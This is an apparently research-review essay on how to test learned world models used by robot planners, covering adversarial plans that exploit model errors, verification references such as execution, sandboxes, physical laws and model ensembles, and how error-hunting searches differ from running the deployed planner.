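The second network, g, trains on pairs of consecutive states from the recorded data and learns to estimate the sum of the five actions between them. It can't recover the individual actions because different blocks of five can lead to the same state. In open space, five steps of length 1 end in the same place as one step of length 5 followed by four of length 0. On TwoRoom, the network predicted the sums accurately (validation R² of 0.96), while a network trained to predict the individual actions did no better than predicting their average.

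During planning, the check calculates the average mismatch for each candidate plan a:

r(a) = (1/H) Σₜ ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖²

Here H is the number of blocks, ẑₜ and ẑₜ₊₁ are the predicted states before and after block t, and s(aₜ) is the sum of the planned actions in that block. The planner then ranks candidates by

c̃(a) = ĉ(a) + λ r(a), with λ = β σ(ĉ)/σ(r)

where ĉ is the usual predicted cost and σ is the standard deviation among the current candidates. Dividing one standard deviation by the other puts the two terms on the same scale, so that β alone sets the weight of the penalty. Tian and colleagues chose β from four values, using about 50 separate problems for each task.

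The check doesn't have to identify every bad plan. It only has to change the ranking, and it puts a working plan ahead of an adversarial one when

λ [r(adversarial) − r(working)] > ĉ(working) − ĉ(adversarial)

The check helps only if the adversarial plan's extra mismatch outweighs its advantage in predicted cost, so it doesn't help when the adversarial plan has the same mismatch as the working one.

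On Wall, the check raised CEM's success rate from 39% to 76% and cut its adversarial rate from 52% to 10%, without correcting the stored positions. It added 0.2% to planning time (3.1% on Cube). Other remedies helped less. Stopping CEM at its best round gave 56% success, penalizing plans on which five separately trained predictors disagreed gave 61%, and an earlier version of the idea, which reads back single actions, gave 64%. The check's largest gain was for MPPI on JEPA-WM, where success rose from 56% to 94%.

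All seven planners with high adversarial rates improved, five of them significantly. Success fell for five of the six planners with low rates, including a drop from 67% to 52% for JEPA-WM on PushT. This may be partly because the penalty can push a planner away from good plans when there are few bad ones to avoid. The check also suits tasks where the actions in a block add up, as movements across a floor do. It helped less on Reacher, where the actions are torques on the joints of an arm.

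### Do other studies find the same thing?

Zhang and Li executed sets of 64 candidate plans from different sources and measured how well the model's score identified the best one in each set. On their scale, 0 means the score always identifies the best candidate and 1 means it does no better than chance. On Wall, the results for action sequences taken from recorded data were 0.05 for JEPA-WM and 0.09 for DINO-WM. For the candidates in CEM's last round, they were 0.38 and 0.50. A tester who used only recorded actions would have missed how much worse the score did on the planner's own candidates. Part of the difference arises because candidates in the last round resemble each other, which makes them harder to rank. The pattern also didn't hold on a Metaworld task, where JEPA-WM's score did worse than chance on recorded actions.

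*CriticJEPA* reports a similar divergence with a different model and a gradient-based planner, on a task where a simulated four-legged "ant" walks through a maze. Over the first 10 optimization steps, the true distance from the goal (measured in latent space) fell from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps it was 23.4, but the predicted distance had kept falling, and the gap between the two had grown from 8.6 to 16.7. When the model was used to choose among eight plans from this planner, it picked the best one 12.0% of the time, about the rate expected by chance (12.5%).

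The evidence is mixed on whether a longer search makes plans worse. With DINO-WM on Wall, Zhang and Li found that a single plan succeeded 16% of the time after 5 rounds of 64 samples and 65% after 30 rounds of 300. This may be consistent with the decline that Tian and colleagues saw, because Zhang and Li tried only two budgets and would have missed a peak between them. They also used a different DINO-WM checkpoint, trained for the JEPA-WM release.

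The papers disagree more sharply about what causes the failures. *Search or Scoring?* attributes most of DINO-WM's failures on Wall to the search. In 19 of 25 failures, a scripted route through the door had a lower predicted cost than any candidate in CEM's last round, so the planner would have chosen a working plan if CEM had sampled it. Search and model error can both contribute to the same failure. CEM may abandon a working plan for one the model overrates, without ever trying a third plan that works and has a lower predicted cost than either. The adversarial rate measures how often a planner ends on a model error, but a better search with the same model might have avoided some of those errors.

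Under the same diagnosis, all 67 of DINO-WM's failures on Metaworld come from the model's predictions. The result is the same for two models trained on recordings of real robots and tested in a simulated kitchen, which is some evidence that the problem isn't confined to toy navigation tasks.

The choice of planner can also cause plans to end on a model error. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* compares two planners on PushT, using JEPA-WM and holding each sampled action for five steps. CEM executes an average of its best candidates, and its plans had a median predicted cost of 0.075 and a true cost of 0.081. The other planner executes only its best-scoring candidate. Its plans often left the range of the training data, and their true cost was four times the predicted cost (0.535 against 0.132). A low adversarial rate for one planner is therefore no evidence of a low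 rate for another planner that uses the same model.

### What replanning hides

Most benchmarks let the agent act, look again and make a new plan, so it can recover from a bad plan. When Tian and colleagues allowed this on Wall, with the released 10-round searches, CEM's success rose to 88% after its second plan. The round-trip check raised the success of the first plan from 54% to 66%, but made almost no difference after the second (89%). In the original tests by Zhou and colleagues, DINO-WM solved 74% of the Wall problems with a single plan and 96% with replanning.

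Replanning helps less when a mistake is hard to undo or the new plan repeats it. Zhang and Li found that it raised JEPA-WM's success rate on Wall from 74% to 88% at the larger search budget, but on PushT only from 67% to 68%. On Cube, Tian and colleagues got 70% with replanning alone and 81% when they added the check, so bad plans were still causing some failures despite replanning.

The first plan matters more for safety than it does for these success rates, because an agent that has driven into a person can't undo it by planning again. The adversarial rate measures only whether the agent reached its goal, not whether it did any harm. It would count a plan as a success even if the agent knocked over a vase on the way, and as a failure if the agent stopped harmlessly just short of the goal.

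The test also depends on a perfect simulator. On Wall, it took 4,440 executions (148 problems with 30 plans each), all starting from an exactly restored state and ending with the true outcome available. On a physical robot, each run would take real time, the starting state would never be quite the same twice, and some plans might damage the robot or its surroundings.

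## How does the tester know that a prediction is wrong?

Some of the plans that the planner produces inside the model depend on model errors, but nothing inside the model shows which ones. If the model has a false gap in a wall, it predicts that the robot will pass through, and repeating the prediction gives the same answer. Tian and colleagues found that scores based on the model's own predictions barely separate failing plans from working ones. A formal check doesn't solve the problem either. *SafeInferCom* (2026) runs robot task plans through a formal validator, but its guarantee doesn't cover anything missing from the task description, or failures in perception and physical execution.

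To confirm an error, the tester needs a reference. Let M be the model's prediction for a plan, R the reference's answer, W what would really happen, and d the distance between any two of them. Then

d(M, R) − d(R, W) ≤ d(M, W) ≤ d(M, R) + d(R, W)

The tester wants to know the model's error relative to the world, d(M, W), but can only measure its difference from a reference, d(M, R). Suppose the reference is a simulator that is always within 5 cm of reality. If the model and the simulator differ by 20 cm, the model is wrong by at least 15 cm. If they differ by 3 cm, the model's true error could be anything from 0 to 8 cm. If the tester uses the model as its own reference, the measured difference is always zero, and the reference's error, d(R, W), is the same error the test was meant to find.

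### Executing the plan

Carrying out the plan in the real world makes d(R, W) almost zero, apart from measurement error, but it is the most expensive option. *World Action Verifier* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes collecting robot data on a wide range of actions as often slow, expensive and sometimes unsafe. Each trial also covers only one plan from one starting state.

Testers can also mistake a failed task for a wrong prediction. If the model predicts that the robot will drop a cup and the robot drops it, the task has failed but the prediction was right. *HaWMPO* (2026), a method for training robot policies inside a world model that generates video, makes this distinction. It therefore compares the generated video with the recorded one for both successful and failed attempts, using measures such as depth and motion.

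When outcomes are partly random, one trial may not show whether a prediction is wrong. Suppose the model predicts that a robot will slip on 10% of its runs. A single slip is consistent with that prediction. Six slips in 20 runs would be good evidence against it, because if the prediction were correct, six or more slips would happen only about 1% of the time.

Real trials work best where they are easy to run, harmless and repeatable, as in a computer game. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. A language model writes the world model as a Python program, and a planner uses the program to search for actions that lead to a reward. The agent carries out the plan and compares each predicted state with the one it observes. If they differ, it abandons the plan, collects a few related observations,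 and has the language model rewrite the program until it reproduces the recorded history.

In one of the games, clicking a cell changes its colour, and at a later level it also changes the tile above. A program without the second rule would mispredict the first click at that level, and the repair would use the failed prediction as a counterexample. Courtis and colleagues call this "goal-directed falsification". Every plan that seeks reward also tests the program, and when a plan fails, the error concerns something that matters for the goal.

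Such plans can't test a rule that the program can't represent. If the program contains no link between a lever and a door, nothing in it would lead the planner to pull the lever. The agent therefore also keeps statistics on what each action does to each type of object, and explores combinations with few or conflicting results. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the language model, the full system completed 20 of the 25 games and scored 78.4% on a measure that compares its efficiency with a human player's. Without the statistics, it completed 12 games and scored 58.2%.

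In nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, the full system observed 920 distinct effects and the reduced one 449. Their programs captured 99.9% and 96.4% of the effects they had observed, so the reduced version did worse mainly because it had observed fewer effects. The reduced version could still explore without the statistics, so these figures don't show how much reward-seeking plans would find alone. Courtis and colleagues tested only deterministic games. Even a program that reproduces everything seen so far may still be wrong about objects the agent has never visited.

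### When a wrong prediction could do damage

A wrong move in a puzzle game wastes one action, but some plans are too dangerous to try. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) studies world models that predict the output of terminal commands. An agent can use these models to check a command before running it. The paper's example of the risk is a script that is supposed to delete old build files from a project folder.

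The script finds the folder through a variable called GITHUB_WORKSPACE. On GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically, this variable normally contains the project's location, and the world model predicts a harmless clean-up. On the agent's machine the variable has no value, so the path becomes /bin, a folder of system programs. Running the command there would reveal the error, but only by deleting those programs.

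The tester can instead run the script in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that can be wiped and restored. Imgrund and colleagues ran 700 test scripts this way, using the container software Docker, and stopped any script that exceeded 30 seconds or 512 MiB of memory. But a sandbox helps only if it matches the deployed machine in the relevant details. If someone had copied this sandbox from GitHub Actions, the variable would have had a value, the script would have deleted the right files, and the dangerous prediction would have passed the test.

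A mismatch between the sandbox and the agent's machine can also produce false alarms. The sandbox ran an older version of Ubuntu Linux, whose command for measuring disk usage lacked a recently added option. Both world models in the study predicted that the command would succeed with that option. It failed in the sandbox, but a newer machine would have accepted the option. Both models also predicted that a network interface called eth0 would be up, but the sandbox had no such interface. Whether these predictions are errors for a deployed agent depends on the machine it runs on.

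Physics simulators take effort to build, but they can run thousands of dangerous plans from exactly the same starting state. If the simulated floor has too much grip, though, a model that makes the same mistake will pass. A model that learned from the simulator's data is especially likely to share its mistakes. Most of the experiments on planners and world models avoid this issue by treating the simulator as the real world, which makes it correct by definition. A tester with a physical robot also has to estimate how wrong the simulator is, which still requires some real trials.

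### Checking against a law

The tester can use a physical law to tell that a prediction is wrong even if nobody knows the right answer. If a robot's top speed is one metre per second and the model predicts that it will cover four metres in a second, the prediction is impossible. The tester doesn't have to execute the plan, so this also works for dangerous ones.

*Actions You Can Handle* (2021) applies a similar idea to plans from a classical planner, which uses hand-written rules instead of a learned model. It first validates a plan against those rules, then uses the proof language Agda to verify that executing the plan will never violate certain other properties that the planning language can't express or can express only awkwardly. These properties are specific to each domain, so someone has to write new ones for every application.

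A law covers only the quantities it mentions, and a wrong prediction can still obey it. On the Wall task, the model had learned from faulty data to underestimate how far an action moves the robot. If the robot's real movements stay within its top speed, the smaller predicted ones do too, so checking predictions against a speed limit would never have exposed the mistake.

### Comparing models with one another

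A tester with no outside reference can train several models and look for plans for which their predictions conflict. If the predictions are of a definite outcome, at least one must be wrong. This method requires training extra models but not executing the plans, and it can cover any plan the models accept as input.

Agreement proves much less. Suppose model i predicts

mᵢ = W + b + eᵢ

where W is the true outcome, b an error that all the models share, and eᵢ the error peculiar to model i. Subtracting one prediction from another cancels b. If three models predict that the robot will stop at 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 metres and it really stops at 6, they are all wrong by about 3 metres but differ by at most 0.2.

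Models trained on the same faulty recordings can easily share an error. On Wall, this may be why penalizing disagreement among five predictors repaired only some of the planner's failures. Models can also share an error because they share a component. If a shared image encoder omits an obstacle from its output, none of the models that rely on it can predict the collision. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studies three models that use the same frozen encoder, which training leaves unchanged. Its explanation of the results depends partly on that sharing, and it cautions that models with learned encoders may behave differently.

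### Looking for signs of trouble in a single model

Some methods estimate a model's reliability from the model itself or from its training data. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) trains a video model to output its confidence along with its prediction. In robot videos, the model's uncertainty generally rose with its error and was high, for example, where the robot touched a pot. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a model on 427 hours of data from 210 tasks. They conclude that errors result from thin data coverage, and they developed three signals that accurately predict where the model will fail.

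*Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) uses such a signal during planning. Jing and Boularias trained a second network to reconstruct the states in DINO-WM's training data, so that a poor reconstruction indicates an unfamiliar state, and added the reconstruction error to CEM's cost function. In a simulated cloth-moving task, the average distance from the goal fell from 9.2 to 5.4, though over only five scenes. They acknowledge that the method is biased against unseen states. That may be acceptable in a cautious planner, but a tester who treated novelty as proof of error would reject correct predictions about new situations and accept wrong ones that end in a familiar-looking state.

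Liu and colleagues object more broadly that nobody can measure a prediction's true error before acting, because it is the difference between the predicted next state and the real one. Methods that estimate the error from the model's own uncertainty, or from disagreement between models, often have the same blind spots as those models. They work fairly well where the model has plenty of data and is already accurate, but are much less reliable in under-explored regions, where verification matters most. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hansen and Wang, because a signal might correctly show where data is thin without showing which predictions there are wrong.

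### Plausible and reachable

World Action Verifier, the method that Liu and colleagues published in April 2026, splits a prediction into two parts that are easier to check. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a next state s′, given the current state s and an action a, is

p(s′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s) × p(a | s, s′) / p(a | s)

The first factor, p(s′ | s), is *state plausibility*, or how likely s′ is to follow s under any action. The second, p(a | s, s′), is *action reachability*, or how well the action explains the change. The denominator is the same for every s′. A prediction that the door robot melts into the wall is implausible. A prediction that it stands in the next room after one small step is plausible as a picture, but the action can't have taken it there.

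A network can learn plausibility from ordinary video, which is far more abundant than recordings labelled with a robot's actions. Learning reachability does require labelled recordings, but only a few features of the scene matter. A network can ignore most of the objects on the table when it infers which way a robot arm moved. Liu and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear case, that this advantage grows when the scene has many irrelevant features, when those features are noisy, and when labelled data is scarce.

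The method then works in a loop:

1. A generator trained on video proposes several plausible future states.
2. An inverse model infers the action that would lead to each one.
3. The world model predicts the result of each action.
4. The robot carries out the action whose predicted result is furthest from the proposed state, and the outcome becomes new training data.

The world model comes last because it is often the least reliable of the three when labelled data is scarce. If it came first, a bad prediction could give the inverse model a state unlike any in its training data. The round-trip check runs the world model first despite this risk, because it has to evaluate plans that the planner has already proposed.

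Liu and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated tasks. It was twice as sample-efficient as existing methods and improved the policies trained with the resulting models by more than 22%. On six robot-arm tasks with the smallest data budget, its prediction error was 11% to 21% lower than the best competing strategy without an inverse model. Its scores also ranked predictions by true error more accurately than its competitors' scores did.

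This makes the method useful for deciding which plans to try first, but the robot still has to execute them. Liu and colleagues say their method relies critically on feedback from the environment to correct the model. Their theoretical guarantee also requires the robot's own movement to be familiar and to depend only on its state and action, not on the rest of the scene. The door robot meets the second condition in open space but not when it pushes against a wall, which is where a false gap would matter.

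### Which errors deserve an expert's time?

An engineer can review a plan without running it, and may recognize a hazard that no simulator or law includes. But people can review only a small fraction of the 9,000 sequences that CEM scores for one problem, and a wrong prediction can look normal. For most of the adversarial plans on Wall, an expert looking at the predicted ending would probably have seen an ordinary picture of a robot at its goal.

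False alarms use up experts' limited time. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, quote a trade publication's warning about "wild-goose chases" after false bugs. They add that false alarms can lead engineers to overlook real errors, or to restrict a model so much that it excludes useful behaviour.

Shrinah and Eder study hand-written models, which list the conditions and effects of each action. A model checker can search such a model for a sequence of actions that breaks a safety rule. They accept a sequence as a counterexample only if it also achieves the planner's goal and contains no unnecessary steps, meaning that no part of it would achieve the goal by itself.

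Their simplest example is a microwave oven with its door open. The safety rule forbids the error state, and an ordinary search finds that pressing "start" leads straight to it. But the planner's goal is to heat food, and pressing "start" with the door open doesn't heat anything. The planner would close the door first and then start the oven, which is safe, so the method discards the counterexample.

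A second example involves a diver who has to photograph an underwater location and return to the surface. Each swim and each photograph uses one tank of oxygen, and the diver can carry four. The safety rule is that the diver must never be away from the entrance without a full tank within reach. Shrinah and Eder ran four searches:

| What the search looks for | What it finds | Would the planner do this? |
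|---|---|---|
| The diver runs out of oxygen | Take one tank and swim to the location | No, this achieves nothing |
| The diver runs out and has taken the photograph | Take two tanks, swim there and take the photograph | Only if the goal leaves out the return |
| The diver runs out and has completed the whole goal, in either order | Take four tanks, complete the dive, then go back in and swim there again | No, the planner stops once it achieves the goal |
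| The diver runs out before completing the whole goal, then completes it | Nothing | – |

The last search was exhaustive, so it proves that no plan without unnecessary steps breaks the rule for this starting point and goal. Such a proof applies only inside the model, so the tester still needs a reference to check whether the model is right.

The result also depends on the goal. Suppose someone shortens the goal to "photograph the location". The two-tank plan now achieves it, and the planner may send the diver down without enough oxygen to return. The model hasn't changed, but the earlier proof no longer applies. Shrinah and Eder propose repeating the search for every goal, which they expect to be feasible when there are few goals. A tester can also keep the discarded sequences and check them again whenever the goal changes, although this won't find new sequences.

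The filter assumes a planner that returns only plans that achieve the goal, without unnecessary steps. CEM, however, returns a plan even if the model predicts that the plan will fall short, and its 25 actions may include detours. The filter could therefore discard unsafe plans that the robot would carry out. A tester of such a planner should keep any unsafe plan it returns, whether or not the plan achieves the goal.

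## Would the same system reach the same errors if told to hunt for them?

An error-hunter can reach different errors from the planner, even with the same search procedure and budget, because its objective ranks plans differently. The planner searches for the plan with the lowest predicted cost, ĉ(a), while the error-hunter searches for the one with the largest gap between predicted and true cost, |ĉ(a) − c(a)|.

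### Five plans in a corridor

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal at the near end of a long corridor. The cost of a plan is the distance from the goal, in metres, at which the robot stops. The robot has five plans:

| Plan | True cost | Predicted cost | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| D | 8 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| E | 30 | 12 | 18 |

Both searches compare all five plans, so neither can miss one by searching too little. Whenever a search finds an error in a plan's prediction, an engineer corrects that prediction and leaves the others unchanged.

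The planner picks B, which has the lowest predicted cost, and the robot stops 9 metres from the goal. After the engineer corrects B's prediction, the planner picks D, whose prediction is also wrong. After that correction, it picks A, whose prediction is right. The hunter finds the error in C first and then the one in E, so neither of its first two errors is one the planner found.

Correcting the two errors the hunter finds removes 58 metres of error from the model, while correcting those the planner finds removes only 12.5 metres. But a robot using the hunter's corrected model still chooses B and stops 9 metres away, while a robot using the planner's corrected model chooses A and stops 3 metres away. The hunter does slightly better if it counts only underestimates. It then finds E and B, and the robot chooses D.

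*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation in a way that fits this example, because the definition depends on the order of policies and ignores the size of the error. A model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true ranking is the reverse. Here the model wrongly ranks B above A, so the robot chooses the worse policy. The model also wrongly ranks E above C, but this is harmless as long as the robot chooses neither. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large, so a tester can't remove them all and has to decide which ones matter.

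### What the planner misses

The planner never finds C, because the model makes C look worse than it is. This does no harm in the example, since C is still a poor plan. But if C's true cost were 1, it would be the best plan available, and the robot would keep choosing A without anyone noticing. Similarly, if a car's model wrongly predicts that braking won't stop the car in time, the planner may swerve into a ditch instead. The model may predict the swerve perfectly, in which case a tester who compares the executed plan with its prediction will find no error.

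In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) trained one model on 12,000 random moves in a small grid world, where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on the other side of a wall. The moves rarely included picking up the key. When the agent picks up the key, the model outputs 0.19 for "carrying the key", but the door opens only above 0.5. The model therefore predicts that every route through the door will fail, so the agent wanders around the first room and never reaches the goal. Running this planner would show that something is wrong, but most of the executed moves are ordinary steps that the model predicts well.

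*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong, or may act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors.

The planner also misses E, which matters only if the goal changes. If the goal moves 12 metres down the corridor, the model predicts that E ends there, so the planner chooses it, and the robot stops 18 metres past the goal. Finding the earlier errors doesn't prevent this. An error that makes a plan look worse for one goal can also make it look better for another. If the goal moves to the 60-metre mark, the model predicts that C will reach it, so the planner may choose C, and the robot will stop 40 metres short.

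Wang, Fan and Huang tested a change of this kind. In their first task, the agent can ignore a colour that is part of the state. In the second, the colour determines which of two cells is the goal, and the other cell is a hazard that ends the run. With a model that mispredicts the colour, the agent succeeded 97% of the time in the first task and 82% in the second, where the errors could lead it into the hazard. With a model that makes similar errors about something neither task uses, the agent succeeded 97% of the time in both.

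### What the hunter wastes its budget on

A search that scores the whole prediction can't distinguish errors in relevant parts of the state from errors in irrelevant parts. In the first task, Wang, Fan and Huang compared two models whose total errors differed by only 1%. One had nearly all its errors in irrelevant parts and succeeded 97% of the time. The other had errors in relevant parts, including the positions of the agent and the key, and succeeded 37% of the time. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error in the relevant parts. However, most of these models had artificial noise, and neither measure reliably ranked the seven that were trained on data.

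Errors that all plans share can also distract a hunter. If the model adds 100 to every predicted cost in the corridor, the hunter has five errors of 82 or more to report, and the planner's choice stays the same. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, measured how large this shared part is. They ran many plans from the same starting state and split the error into two parts:

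(1/K) Σⱼ ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + (1/K) Σⱼ ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖²

Here K is the number of plans, pⱼ is the latent state the model predicts for the end of plan j, zⱼ is the encoding of the state the plan actually reaches, and p̄ and z̄ are their averages over the K plans. The first term on the right is the shared error, and the second is the error specific to each plan.

One study tested four types of model on four tasks, with 300 plans from each of 256 starting states per task. The shared error was larger than the plan-specific error in 14 of the 16 combinations. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the plan-specific error improved the ranking of the plans and the quality of the best 30 more than correcting only the shared error did. In those cases, a search that maximizes total error would be rewarded mostly for the shared error, which is less useful to correct. But in a separate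 study of another model in the same paper, correcting the shared error helped more on two tasks. A shared error in the latent state can still change the order of the plans because the cost is a squared distance from the goal.

The length of the predictions also matters. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model whose one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. When the goal was further away, planning with the two most accurate versions did worse than acting at random. A search for large one-step errors could miss whatever went wrong over the longer plans. But with only three versions, another difference between them, such as how much history each one received, may have caused the poor planning.

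### The noisy television

Some of the largest differences between prediction and outcome come from chance rather than mistakes in the model. For example, a sixth plan in the corridor, F, might stop either 0 or 100 metres from the goal with equal probability. The model correctly predicts an average of 50, but every run of F differs from that prediction by 50 metres, more than C's error of 40. No repair can remove the difference, so the hunter picks F instead of C in every search.

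Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a curious agent that keeps watching static on a screen because it can never predict the next image. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) reproduced the problem in a grid of 900 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. The pattern is fixed in half of the cells and random on every visit in the other half. An agent explored the grid for 35,000 steps while a world model learned to predict the patterns. Bhaskara and Wang then measured the model's error on the fixed patterns.

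An agent rewarded for prediction error soon spent all its time among the random cells, and its model's final error was 7.11. A model that predicts grey for every pixel would score 7.07, so this one had learned practically nothing about the fixed patterns. With random exploration, the final error was 2.35. The paper's method estimates how much error would remain after training and rewards the agent only for the excess, which reduced the final error to 1.86.

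Robots have a similar problem with large movements. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) point out that rewarding raw error favours large actions, because they tend to cause large changes, which are harder to predict. They corrected for this by comparing each error with the error normally expected in that situation. The same bias may explain why Güzel and colleagues' error-hunting agent thrashed the camera in Minecraft.

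These corrections were designed for training, so a tester should be careful about using them. Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that their estimate of the remaining error also includes whatever the model is unable to learn. Seeking out such errors is pointless in training, but they may be the most important ones in a test. If the model's image encoder can't represent a thin glass door, the model will always be wrong about the door, and subtracting the expected error would hide the problem.

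It is safer to measure the noise directly by running the same plan several times from the same state. For a prediction m and an outcome W with mean μ and variance σ²,

E[(m − W)²] = (m − μ)² + σ²

Only the first term is an error in the model's average prediction. For F, that term is zero and σ² is 2,500. The tester needs enough runs to estimate μ. After 25 runs of F, the average outcome would typically be within about 10 metres of 50, close enough to rule out an error as large as C's but not one as small as B's.

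### Why the same machinery ends up elsewhere

The corridor example shows that a different objective is enough to make the two searches diverge. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the term "objective mismatch" in a related sense, for training a model to predict accurately and then using it to maximize reward. Here the mismatch is between two ways of searching the same model.

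*Exploration via Planning for Information about the Optimal Trajectory* (Mehta, Char and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a planner's results depend on its objective. The experiment kept the type of model and the planner (a variant of CEM) the same and changed only what the planner searched for: reward, states where the model was uncertain, or information about the best course of action for the task. Each version trained its own model on the data it collected. On a simulated robot arm, the version seeking task information needed 251 samples to solve the problem, and the one seeking reward needed 751. The one seeking uncertainty hadn't solved it after 1,000. The model trained on task information had the lowest error at the points the planner used, but not on a test set spread evenly over all states. Uncertainty is only a proxy for error, so the experiment doesn't directly test a planner told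 to search for errors.

Hunting for errors also requires the true outcome of every candidate, while testing an ordinary search requires it only for the final plan. A CEM planner hunting for errors uses 9,000 true outcomes on one Wall problem. That many would be enough to check the final plans of 9,000 ordinary searches, which would score 81 million candidates in the model. To follow the gradient of the error, a gradient-based planner also needs the gradient of the true outcome, which a physical robot doesn't provide. A planner can search for uncertainty instead, as Mehta and colleagues' planner did. This requires no true outcomes, but it misses any error where the model's uncertainty is low.

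The third cause is the proposal distribution. A search can only select among the candidates this distribution supplies, and designers usually choose or train it for tasks. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* shows that the effect can be strong even without training. DINO-WM's standard planner draws the five actions in a block independently, so pushes in opposite directions largely cancel out. The paper's alternative draws one action and holds it for the whole block, and this change alone avoided more than half of the failures.

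Whether actions are held or independent would also affect a planner told to search for errors. On PushT, an action block's average push along one axis reaches the strength typical of the training data 37% of the time with held actions, but 4.7% of the time with independent ones. Suppose an error appears only after two strong blocks in the same direction. With held actions, about 10 of the first 300 candidates would reach it, while with independent actions there is about a 15% chance that any would.

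A proposal network trained on successful plans could favor certain actions much more strongly. If it never proposes driving backwards, an error search that uses it won't reveal that the model is wrong about reversing, however large the error. The tester can give the search a broader distribution of proposals, but it will then also reach plans that the deployed planner would never evaluate.

### Safety errors that don't affect the score

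Some errors don't affect the planner's score. If only the distance from the goal counts, for example, the error about the vase beside the robot's door makes no difference. Wang, Fan and Huang prove that when a planner uses only the relevant part of each prediction, errors in the rest don't reduce the agent's reward. They call these errors "provably free". Breaking the vase is free in the same sense if the designers left it out of the reward.

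The planner may still come across such an error by chance. Suppose it chooses a route past the vase in one run out of 1,000. A test of 50 runs then has about a 5% chance of including such a route. Over 10,000 runs in deployment, the robot would take it about 10 times on average.

A planner told to hunt for errors can look for these, provided its error measure includes the vase and the reference records what happens to it. So somebody has to think of the vase beforehand, or at least compare the complete predicted state with the real one. Comparing complete states brings back the irrelevant errors and the noise.

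### Hunting near the best plan

One way to keep the hunter relevant is to let it search only among plans that the planner might plausibly choose. The tester sets a margin m and requires

ĉ(a) ≤ ĉ(best) + m

where ĉ(best) is the lowest predicted cost at that moment. Among the plans that qualify, the hunter looks for the largest error. In the corridor, with each find corrected before the next search, the results are:

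| Search | Errors found, in order | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | B, D | C, E |
| Hunter, margin of 1 | B, D | C, E |
| Hunter, margin of 10 | E, B, D | C |
| Hunter, no margin | C, E, B, D | None |

With a margin of 10, the first search covers every plan with a predicted cost of up to 12, which is barely enough to include E. With a margin of 1, it covers only A, B and D, and the hunter finds exactly what the planner finds. Either margin excludes the noisy plan F, whose predicted cost is 50, but a noisy plan with a low predicted cost would still be included.

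Researchers already study this kind of constraint for other purposes. In planning with hand-written models, *top-quality planning* means finding every plan up to a given cost. *Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning* (2024) describes a version that treats some plans as equivalent and needs only one from each group, so a tester wouldn't have to execute a hundred variations of one route. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (2021) presents a method for finding policies that differ as much as possible while each achieves at least a fraction α of the best value. Lowering α allows more policies. A tester could similarly search the model for a varied set of plans within the margin and execute only those. The search wouldn't require a reference, but the tester might miss an error that lies between the chosen plans.

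Choosing a margin means assuming a limit on how much future goals will change plans' predicted costs. Suppose a new goal changes every plan's predicted cost by at most δ. The predicted cost of the plan chosen for the new goal can have fallen by at most δ, and that of the old best plan can have risen by at most δ, so the new choice was within 2δ of the best under the old goal. If the hunter finds and corrects every error within a margin of 2δ, the prediction for the plan chosen under the new goal will be accurate.

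In the corridor, moving the goal changes each predicted cost by no more than the distance moved, so the gap between two costs changes by at most twice that distance. A margin of 10 therefore covers goal moves of up to 5 metres, and a margin of 1 covers moves of up to half a metre. Although it wasn't guaranteed to, the margin of 10 also catches E, which causes trouble when the goal moves 12 metres.

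This reasoning works for small changes, but when a colour that meant nothing starts to separate the goal from a hazard, a plan can go from excellent to disastrous, and a margin around the old best plan offers little protection. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) analyses the general case. It calls two models equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they produce the same value updates for that set. A wrong model can be equivalent to the truth when the set is small. As the set grows, fewer wrong models qualify, until only the perfect model is left. A tester who wants to allow for every possible goal therefore has to treat every error as relevant and hunt without a margin.

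That is expensive. *World Action Planner* (2026) restates a theorem by Jin and colleagues on how much exploration is enough to plan well for every reward function at once. For a world with |S| states, |A| actions and episodes of H steps, the number of episodes grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

H⁵ |S|² |A| / ε²

where ε is the permitted loss. Doubling the number of states multiplies this by four, and doubling the length of the episodes multiplies it by 32. It is an upper bound, so a clever method might need less. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains part of the difficulty. An agent that seeks a known reward covers the informative states as a by-product, but without a known reward it has to build up that coverage deliberately.

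### When the unchanged planner is the better test

Few developers need a model that is right for every possible goal. If a robot will only ever drive to one end of the corridor, C and E are irrelevant, and the planner finds both errors that would have sent the robot to the wrong place. It finds them first, without using the reference during the search. Running the planner unchanged, as Tian and colleagues did, is the most faithful test for errors that the deployed planner will act on.

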